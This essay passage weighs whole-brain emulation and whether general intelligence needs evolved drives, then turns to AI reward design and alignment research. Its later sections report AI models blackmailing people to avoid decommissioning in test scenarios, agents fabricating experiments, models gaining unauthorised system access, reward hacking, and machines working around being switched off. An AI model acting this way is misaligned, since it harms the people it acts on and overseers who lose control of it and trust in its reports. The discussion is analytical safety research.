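A wiring map of a mouse's brain can't fully explain the animal's hunger, because it leaves out the ghrelin in the blood that activates the AgRP neurons, the receptors that detect ghrelin, and the lasting change by which these neurons make food more rewarding. Electron microscope images also don't show the active genes that distinguish the hypothalamus's many types of cell.

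Suppose that a taste of sugar sends 4 units of input to a feeding neuron that needs 5 to fire. In a hungry fly, a hormone strengthens the synapse's effect by half, so the neuron receives 6 and the fly eats. Without the hormone, in a fly that has just eaten, the neuron receives only 4 and doesn't fire. The map shows the same synapse in both flies. Eon Systems says its model largely lacks internal states, hormones, learning and changes in connections, so nothing obvious would make its simulated fly lose interest in the banana as it eats.

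The wiring may still show some of what makes up a drive. The male fly map has 289 types of neuron that the female map lacks, the female map has 71 that the male map lacks, and another 138 types differ between the sexes. Some of these neurons are probably part of courtship circuits. Researchers could see where such a circuit is and what it connects to, but would still need to know what switches it on.

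Learning is also hard to emulate. When a simulated dopamine neuron signals that a reward was better than expected, the emulation learns nothing unless its synapses change in response. A static map shows the connections formed by past learning but not the rule for changing them, which neuroscientists still debate. Without such a rule, an emulation would never remember meeting anyone new. If the rule were wrong, the emulation might begin as a good copy of a person and then gradually lose her habits and tastes.

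Researchers may not be able to recover even the past learning. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes whole brain emulation, supports a campaign with a planned $100,000 grand prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from preserved brain tissue. Copying a memory might be easier than decoding one, but only if the scan captured the details that store it.

The same condition applies to drives, so engineers must know which physical details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out by measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, and testing which details a model can do without. Even *C. elegans* would be a fair test of drives, because it goes still after a large meal and males will leave food to search for a mate. A simulated worm that did both without being programmed to do either would be much stronger evidence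 that the drives had been reproduced than one that only moved realistically.

### The price of a mouse or a human

Mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about 16,500 dollars per neuron for the first worm and about 100 dollars in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards 1 dollar by 2030, and uses budgets of 1 billion dollars for a mouse and 100 billion for a human as thresholds. Multiplying by the number of neurons shows why the projection matters so much:

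| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 7 billion dollars | 8.6 trillion dollars |
| 1 dollar | 70 million dollars | 86 billion dollars |

The figure in the top row may be too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a zebrafish larva. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 study by the research funder Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and human proofreading another 7 to 21 billion. The imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest software makes at least ten times fewer of the key errors, so proofreading a cubic millimetre of mouse brain now costs about as much as imaging it. If that held for a whole brain, Wellcome's imaging figures would imply a total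 of 400 to 600 million dollars.

A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the speed Wellcome assumed, imaging a whole human brain in five years would take more than 60,000 microscopes. The pictures would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression, compared with about a million terabytes for a mouse brain. So far, researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at this resolution and fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

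Running a copy of a brain looks easier than making one. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Four to seven of the largest current AI chips could hold that much, but passing signals between them fast enough is hard. More realistic neurons would need more memory. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names data as the main bottleneck, and suggests that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a bee's, might be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars.

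With enough funding, scientists can map the wiring of a mammal's brain sooner than they can record the activity of all its neurons. They can spend years mapping a dead brain, but they have to record a living one without harming it. The best methods record about a million of a mouse's neurons, or around 1%, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording them all individually.

### Learning from recordings instead

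A growing number of teams are training networks directly on recorded brain activity instead of mapping the brain's wiring. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced the Digital Brain Project, which aims to do this for people. The team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is far more per person than was used for TRIBE v2, a model of human brain activity released in March. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that TRIBE v2 was trained on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people.

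The Stanford team will record volunteers' brain activity with two machines. A powerful MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in areas about a millimetre across, but slowly. A helmet of magnetic sensors tracks activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other laboratories' data. The team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone when Chan (2026) reported on the project in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*.

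The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of recording as well as behaviour could reach a resolution comparable to that of electrodes inside the brain. This might work if only a few patterns of fine-grained brain activity could produce all the measurements. But if very different patterns would produce the same measurements, more hours of recording won't show which pattern is right. Zanichelli and colleagues barely discuss such scans in their report because the scans can't resolve single neurons.

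By their definition, Stanford's model would be a simulation, and critics doubt that it could teach us much about how brains work. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that these models may remain "incredible prediction machines", with too many adjustable numbers to yield a simple law. It adds that most results so far cover one brain region, or several during similar tasks. Bing Brunton, of the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault, who proposed ways to recover the brain's reward functions, debated the issue in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they also discussed whether understanding the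 brain requires modelling the body.

Stanford's researchers want to predict where to stimulate a diseased brain to make it healthier, and accurate predictions would be useful even if nobody understood how the model made them. But the model needs data from the relevant conditions. A network trained on scans of people watching and describing films will learn little about hunger unless the same people are also scanned when hungry. The scanner's resolution may also be too low. The cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 neurons, and if the hypothalamus is similarly dense, a single reading there would combine signals from the cells that make someone want food with signals from thousands of cells that do something else.

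## General intelligence without evolved drives

An engineer who wants software to prove theorems or diagnose boilers may not care whether it ever gets hungry. If intelligence doesn't depend on drives, anyone who wants only human abilities can ignore much of what makes a brain hard to copy. Some researchers suspect that it does depend on them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People become intelligent by learning, and evolved rewards guide that learning.
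2. Nothing simpler than evolved rewards can do the same work.
3. Machines without something like evolved rewards will therefore fall short of general intelligence.

The first premise is fairly safe, since babies explore and seek company long before anyone teaches them to. The second is much harder to defend. The conclusion also depends on what counts as "something like" an evolved reward. Large language models already learn from rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If these count, the conclusion rules out almost nothing. The argument is worth testing only if the phrase means a varied set of built-in motives, such as curiosity, fear and shame.

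"General intelligence" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the ability to do every job or the ability to learn one. Sutskever told Patel that humans have only the second, because any one person lacks most of the knowledge needed for the first. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but can become a programmer or a doctor. A machine could have the knowledge without the ability to learn, or the ability to learn without the knowledge.

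### Knowledge in the training signals

Marblestone makes the most direct case for drives. In Asterisk he divides modern AI into architectures (how a network is arranged), learning rules (how its connections change) and training signals (what the changes are supposed to achieve). He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. A language model is first trained on one simple signal, the probability it gave to the word that came next.

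Marblestone suggested to Patel that the brain has many signals that guide learning, for different areas and different stages of growing up, which together form a curriculum. A baby drawn to faces and voices spends her first months on what she will need to learn to talk. A chick that finds it rewarding to follow its mother learns from her. Over countless generations, selection favored the signals that led to useful learning, so on this view much of the information from evolution is in what the brain sets out to learn.

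The idea fits well with a small genome, because an instruction to attend to faces takes up little room and leaves the child to learn whose faces they are. But Marblestone calls the idea a hunch and mentions other possible explanations for how people learn so much from so little. The cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word from the ones before it. For example, a person can picture a broken plate after hearing a crash in the kitchen, or expect the crash after seeing the plate slip. If this is the brain's advantage, a machine could have it without any drives. Another possibility is that the brain starts with useful assumptions about the world, such as that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. Marblestone says these explanations are hard to tell apart while nobody knows what learning rule the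 cortex uses.

### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever came to the subject of drives through a patient who lost his emotions and could then hardly make a decision, much like Damasio's Elliot. Sutskever took the case as a hint that emotions, hardcoded by evolution, modulate the human value function. A teenager learning to drive can feel straight away that she is driving badly, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, and after about ten hours she can manage. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until it gets a grade at the end.

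An invented task with ten stages, each needing one correct choice, shows how much difference this can make. One learner finds out only at the end whether all ten choices were right, and starts again if they weren't. The other finds out after each choice, and repeats that stage until it chooses correctly. The table gives the average number of choices each makes before finishing, if neither improves along the way.

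| Chance of a correct choice | Grade only at the end | Signal after every choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 million | 40 |
| 50% | about 10,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 29 | 11 |

Sutskever doesn't think a value function is essential. He told Patel that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. The top row suggests that "more slowly" can mean never, but the bottom row suggests that a learner that already makes good guesses can get by with a grade at the end. So whether a machine needs a built-in sense of how things are going depends a great deal on what it knows when it starts.

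A value function is learned from experience, so the role Sutskever suggests for evolution is only to supply something fixed that keeps the human value function sensible. He calls the human value function very robust, with a few exceptions such as addiction. He also thinks emotions are so useful because they are simple, since a simple rule can work tolerably well in a wide range of situations, including modern ones. This emphasis on simplicity is hard to reconcile with Marblestone's picture of an elaborate curriculum.

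### A missing learning algorithm

Byrnes also expects language models to fall short of general intelligence, but mainly for another reason. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), he writes that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a big, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is more powerful than large language models. In the previous year's *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that nobody knows how this algorithm works, but somebody will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and general intelligence and then superintelligence will follow.

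He believes in such an algorithm because people went from farming to rockets with the same brain design, and neither has much to do with life on the savannah. According to Asterisk, he expects the eventual machine to plan with a model of the world that it continually updates. It would need at least a simple steering subsystem, because a planner needs a goal, but that is a much weaker requirement than a full set of human drives.

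Marblestone attributes the brain's abilities mostly to its rewards, while Byrnes attributes them mostly to its learning algorithm. If language models turn out to have a ceiling, that alone won't show which of them is right. Investors are also backing other ideas about what is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who favour world models (networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change), pure reinforcement learning, or neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic.

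### What models do without drives

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that machines need drives as specific as those that evolved in the brain. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described a "bitter lesson". As Asterisk summarises it, simple general methods with enormous amounts of computation and data did better than hand-crafted details, whether or not the brain had inspired them. In 2013 DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari games partly by replaying past experience, as the hippocampus does, and partly from errors like those that dopamine neurons signal. Language models went much further with an architecture that owes little to the brain.

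Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" implies that more data will eventually beat an engineer's list of drives, because the list is hand-crafted detail. But the lesson generalises from a few decades of research. Evolution was also a simple method with an enormous amount of computation, and it produced drives, so the lesson counts more against writing drives by hand than against having them.

What models can now do is better evidence. According to a 2026 post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, OpenAI researchers told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In the reported proof, a flow that starts out smooth, with a smooth force acting on it, "blows up" in a finite time. A proof of this answers one of the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians chose as some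 of the hardest in their subject. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on the problem with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They had already released proofs of related results, which they verified with the proof checker Lean.

AI agents can now do software projects that would take a person days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days for each of two research questions. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but their research was poor. Kirgis and colleagues also mention OpenAI's announcement in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks.

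AI agents still perform unevenly. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. Evolved drives such as hunger or shame seem unlikely to help with those coding tasks.

These models learned to predict text and then practised on tasks that gave a reward. Nobody gave them affection or a fear of embarrassment. Such drives therefore can't be necessary for mathematics or for much of software engineering. If they are necessary for any abilities, it must be those that the same training has so far failed to produce.

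### Sutskever's argument about priors

Sutskever's own argument seems to point away from evolution. It concerns priors, which are what a learner effectively assumes before it sees any data. People are extremely good at moving around and at seeing. Squirrels needed to move well too, so evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to build in a prior for locomotion. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but they don't pick up a new physical skill as fast as a person does. As for seeing, Sutskever remembers being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although a five-year-old has spent most of his time at home.

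Evolved priors can't explain human ability in mathematics or programming, which hardly existed until recently. Models now beat the average person at both, but Sutskever thinks people are still better at learning them. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and that their advantage comes from something fundamental rather than a complicated prior.

A student who learns to program in a few months can't be relying on innate knowledge of programming, though she might be relying on older abilities that transfer, such as language or a sense of space. The argument is also about priors, which are different from drives. Curiosity and a wish to impress people can keep someone working on a proof, even though neither evolved for proofs. Sutskever himself makes the same point about simple emotions, which he thinks still serve people well in a world nothing like the one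 they evolved in. His argument therefore counts heavily against a specialised module for mathematics, but hardly at all against the idea that general-purpose drives help people learn it.

Classifying what machines lack helps to separate evolved abilities from evolved drives. If a robot is clumsier than a squirrel, evolution may well be the reason, but the squirrel's advantage is probably in its circuits for movement and balance, and a robot wouldn't acquire those by being given a drive to find food.

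### Evolution's work, borrowed through text

Someone who thinks general intelligence requires drives could argue that language models rely on human drives. The people who wrote the text that models learn from did so because they were curious, ambitious, lonely or afraid of being wrong. Sutskever describes this text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". A physics textbook, for example, leaves out most of the dull things its author might have looked into and most of the mistakes. A model trained on it gets the results of centuries of motivated research without having to do that research itself.

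This is surely correct as history. It also explains why a reward at the end of a task works much better for language models than it would for a newborn animal. A model that has read thousands of proofs starts near the bottom row of the table above, where its guesses are usually good and a final reward is enough. An animal that starts near the top row would die before its first useful reward.

A model can draw quite directly on human curiosity. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI's researchers whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. If a model does learn from people working on the same problem, some of the curiosity behind its proof comes from them.

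But this reply contradicts the original conclusion, because a machine that can get what it needs from the written record of other minds' drives doesn't need drives of its own. Human students borrow in the same way. Almost all who know calculus learned it from others, and nobody concludes that they aren't intelligent.

AI proofs of open problems are strong evidence that a model trained on human writing can go beyond it, because nobody had written those proofs down. Reinforcement learning helps explain how. The model tries many approaches and learns from those that a checker confirms, including some that no person has tried. This requires something that can recognise success, such as a proof checker. In subjects without one, a model has to rely more on human judgement, either from text or from people who grade its work. If evolved drives matter for ability anywhere, it is probably in these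 subjects.

### How much data people need

Sutskever says that a 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 15 years encounters about 110 million words. Language models train on trillions of words, and one trillion is about 9,000 times the teenager's total. Counting words overstates the difference, because the teenager has also spent 15 years seeing and touching things, but people blind from birth also learn to talk and reason from far less text than a model needs.

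Drives could account for part of this gap. A curious child chooses much of what she learns from. She asks about what she doesn't understand and ignores what she already knows, while a model in the first phase of its training takes whatever text comes next. To separate the effect of choosing better data from that of learning more from the same data, one could train a model on everything a particular child saw and heard, in the same order. The child's curiosity would already have selected the data, so if the model still learned far less than she did, either her drives helped in some other way or she learned more for reasons unrelated to them.

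Sutskever's comparison of two competitive programming students suggests that the ability to learn matters more than drives. One student practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first. Both students have the same kinds of human drives, and the first is, if anything, more driven.

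Some explanations of the gap don't involve drives. Sutskever mentions that neurons may do more computation than people think. Gwern (2024) speculates in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a network with far more connections than its data seems to require, trained with unusually large adjustments, might jump from memorising examples to learning the rule behind them. Nobody has shown that either idea explains how children learn, but both are at least as specific as the explanation from drives.

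### Learning on the job

A person who starts a new job is usually bad at it for a few weeks and then improves. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI learns in this fully continuous way, because its knowledge is fixed once its training ends. A model can consult notes from last week, but that is different from becoming more skilled. Byrnes and Sutskever both think this limitation matters, while some AI researchers think it doesn't, since a large enough model may already know enough.

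To learn on the job, a machine must change its connections without damaging what it has already learned. That is a problem about learning rules, and a fear of failure wouldn't solve it. The machine must also decide what is worth learning when no one is grading its work. Drives might well help with that, as they do for a learner driver who can tell she took a corner badly. An engineer could instead have a second model judge the first one's work, as companies already do in some training. Whether this is good enough probably depends on the job, since it is much easier to judge whether a program runs than whether a colleague left a meeting annoyed.

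### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

The clearest current gap is in open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. Some of the best evidence for this gap comes from an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run.

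The experiment used the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own thinking, and more money for running experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

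Some of the agents' failures look like a lack of motivation. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also had AI reviewers check their drafts over dozens of rounds. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

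A person in that position might be bored, worried or ashamed, and any of these could push her to start again. The agents had negative reviews of the work, but these didn't change what they did next. They were a little like Elliot, who could predict the consequences of his options but still not choose. This is the best reason I can find in these results for taking the argument from drives seriously.

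A more mundane explanation is that agents get little practice at abandoning tasks because training rewards them for finishing. If so, more practice on long projects might fix the problem without anything like boredom. The evidence is also thin. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A second run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, but companies have since released stronger models.

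Two tests from October also found large gaps. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that was never done or numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

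Shame and the fear of being caught keep many human researchers from inventing experiments, so this gap plausibly concerns drives, or at least motives. But it is also partly a gap in honesty, and dishonesty can hide how capable an agent is, because inventing an experiment doesn't show whether the agent could have done it.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked recent models to invent a new training technique and compared the results with a technique from a human paper the models had never seen. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The comparison was demanding, because Owen and Bye chose a technique that had worked, and most human ideas don't work. Nothing in the result suggests that a lack of drives in particular was the cause. The models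 could measure how well each technique did, so they had feedback to guide them, but they still didn't find a good enough idea.

Researchers could test the role of drives in open-ended work by training two copies of the same model on long projects. Both would get a grade at the end, but one would also get a reward for trying new approaches and a penalty for staying with a failing one. If only that copy learned to abandon dead ends on new questions, that would be some direct evidence for the argument from drives. If the other copy learned to do this equally well after a reasonable amount of practice, the final grade would have been enough to teach this ability too.

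## Designing a machine's rewards, with evolution as the precedent

Even an engineer who wants to reproduce only human abilities may have to give a machine some motives. A machine that runs a warehouse for months without supervision needs a reason to report its mistakes instead of hiding them. Developers already try to instil such motives through training. Natural selection also produced motives, by favouring animals that left more offspring, and people who study AI disagree about whether that precedent should worry them.

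### The argument from evolution

People want things other than the fitness that natural selection favored in their ancestors. If training an AI resembles selection, a developer who rewards an AI for being helpful could end up with one that cares about something else that correlated with helpfulness during training.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective used to score a system in training from any objective the trained system itself pursues. The two can lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a cleaning robot in houses where all the litter is red and nothing else is. A robot whose objective is to remove litter and one whose objective is to remove red things would get the same score in every house, so the scores can't favour the right one. In a house with red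 shoes, the second robot would throw out the shoes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would have goals that nobody chose, and would kill everyone in pursuing them.

These conclusions follow from human evolution only if training resembles selection in whatever respect led people to want things other than fitness, and if developers fail to notice the unintended goals in time or can't correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires the goals to be deadly, which would take a far more capable machine than a robot that throws out shoes.

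### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that selection shaped only how people learn and what they find rewarding, while training shapes an AI's behaviour directly.

| Process | What it changes | What it scores | How often it makes a change |
|---|---|---|---|
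| Natural selection | Genes | Surviving offspring | Once a generation |
| A person's learning | Connections between neurons | Innate rewards and errors of prediction | Perhaps twice a second |
| AI training | Connections in a network | Errors of prediction and rewards chosen by developers | After each batch of examples |

Natural selection couldn't correct a person who learned to want the wrong thing, but developers can stop the training, look at what the model does, and change the examples or the rewards.

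Pope also objects to treating modern people as a system that was trained on the savannah and then failed in the city. Someone born in a city learns what she wants there. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs", so the differences between them don't show what happens when a developer trains one system and then uses it somewhere new. This is a good point about learned wants, but it works less well for innate drives, since the city-dweller's liking for sugar came from her ancestors' surroundings.

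Human evolution may also be a poor guide because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who valued it. A language model has encountered the concepts of honesty and kindness in millions of documents before anyone rewards it for either. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves noted a similar difference.

Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it well behaved stop working. People who expect this often point to the human leap from stone tools to rockets. Pope attributes that leap to culture, which began to preserve learning that used to be lost. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection takes a single step, and for most of history nearly all of that learning died with the learner. Once culture preserved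 even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster. Developers don't discard learning on that scale, so Pope doesn't expect a similar leap in AI. He does think AI could speed up its own progress by doing AI research or by choosing its own training data. The second seems riskier to him because it might move a model away from human values.

Pope argues instead from a comparison between training and what a person learns in one lifetime. People tend to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding, so someone who grew up happily with dogs will probably want dogs to exist in the future. This can reassure a developer only if training rewards the right things. For example, a child whose parents reward her for looking sorry may learn to feel sorry or just to pretend.

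Some writers see evolution's record as a success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence has greatly increased human fitness, and that we find no ruins left by earlier species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing. That is true so far, though falling birth rates make the precedent less reassuring. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* proposes that fitness only measures how strongly selection favoured a trait. On this view, selection favoured a liking for sweetness and produced one, so AIs should mostly do what training selected them to do. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the dispute, similarly objects that developers routinely train systems for specific tasks and get what they trained for.

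Even if that is true, developers need to know what they have selected for. If the people grading a model can't tell honest answers from convincing ones, training selects for convincing answers, whether or not they are honest.

### A reward for smiles

Choosing a machine's reward would be difficult even without evolution as a precedent. In 2002 Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would maximise human happiness. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recounts that Yudkowsky responded by asking how such a machine would measure its success. If it counted smiling faces, it would score highest by filling the universe with tiny smileys.

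The same thing can go wrong on a smaller scale. A hypothetical care home with ten residents might have a machine whose reward is the number of smiling faces its camera detects.

| What the machine does | Smiling faces in view | Residents it cheers up |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1 | 0 |
| Chats and plays music | 4 | 6 |
| Pesters everyone to smile | 7 | 0 |
| Prints a poster of 500 smiling faces | 500 | 0 |

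Smiles are a good proxy for happiness only while nobody is trying to produce them for their own sake. A machine that can only wait or chat will chat, and its designer will see the reward and the residents' spirits rise together. A more capable machine can get a far higher reward with the poster. If the designer then stops counting printed faces, pestering still earns more than chatting, 7 to 4.

Hibbard and others have answered that a machine which takes smileys for happiness can't be very intelligent, but a machine could understand what its designer meant and still print the poster, if all it wants is a higher count. It is less certain that it would want that. A learner that has earned all its rewards by chatting might come to like chatting itself, much as most people don't want to spend their lives on a drug that stimulates their reward circuits.

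Steven Byrnes doubts that designers can get inventive machines that don't exploit loopholes in their rewards. In his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that people want AI to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of, and a loophole is one of those. Researchers now deal with loopholes by switching the learner off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once a machine plans well enough to foresee being switched off and work around it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch.

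### How far training carries over

Researchers can now test whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns from emails that a man named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

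In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They measured how often it gave in to temptations to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared versions of the model trained on different sets of examples. The sizes of these sets are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

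| What the examples showed | Size | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resisting them and giving ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Yet training on this set worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the tests, and it gave the best result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on close copies of the tests carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often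 than later models did.

The reasons in the examples seem to have mattered more than the actions. Before using the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the model gave in 19% of the time.

In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

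Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Anthropic had mostly used chats to teach its models to behave well, so when the models had to act on their own, they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

These results give Pope some support, because a fairly small amount of well-chosen text changed a model's behaviour in situations unlike any in that text. They also give Hubinger and colleagues some support, because examples of the right behaviour without the reasons for it had so little effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their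 intended character they had trained on first. The same examples were compatible with more than one set of values, just as the two cleaning robots' scores were.

Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of a team's plans, so it can't be compared with Kutasov and colleagues' percentages, but it is compatible with their finding that some kinds of training carried over badly. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes bad motives harder to spot.

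AI systems have also misbehaved outside fiction. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during security tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately removed safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to what the smile-counting machine does.

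In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out misbehaviour in untested situations, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit loopholes if its rewards encouraged that.

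### Byrnes's two options

Byrnes thinks that we can infer little from language models about a machine that learns as the brain does. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating text, and in his view they pick up some common sense about instructions in the same way. A brain-like machine would instead keep learning from rewards, which its programmers would have to write. If they wrote a reward that was always zero, the machine would act at random forever and would never start to pursue justice.

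Designers could choose rewards meant to keep the machine under human control. The machine might want to do whatever its supervisor wants at that moment, or it might want only to finish one limited job, such as designing a better solar cell. Either goal is hard to turn into a reward that a program can calculate. A reward for the supervisor's approval, for instance, also rewards hiding bad news from the supervisor. Designers could instead try to build a machine with no preferences about the future, which would have little reason to resist being switched off. But Byrnes expects that such a machine would achieve very little and that a less careful company would overtake its makers.

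The other option is to model the rewards on human social instincts, which Byrnes traces, like hunger, to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Researchers have found cell groups in rodents that control parenting and others that control aggression. If someone worked out how the human versions make people care about each other, programmers could write similar rewards for a machine.

This option at least has a precedent, since billions of people care about their friends. The precedent is mixed, because people with much the same instincts can be cruel. Nobody knows how these social instincts work in enough detail to write them down, and Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning researchers lack even the theoretical language to describe how they work. These researchers have put far more effort into maximising rewards than into deciding what the rewards should be. Their few ideas for choosing rewards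 include curiosity and inferring rewards from behaviour, and Byrnes wants dozens more.

He thinks a good upbringing wouldn't make up for a bad reward function. Parents can shape a child's behaviour while she lives with them, but she may settle on different habits after years in a distant city. A machine that keeps learning would likewise end up with whatever habits suited its rewards and the real world.

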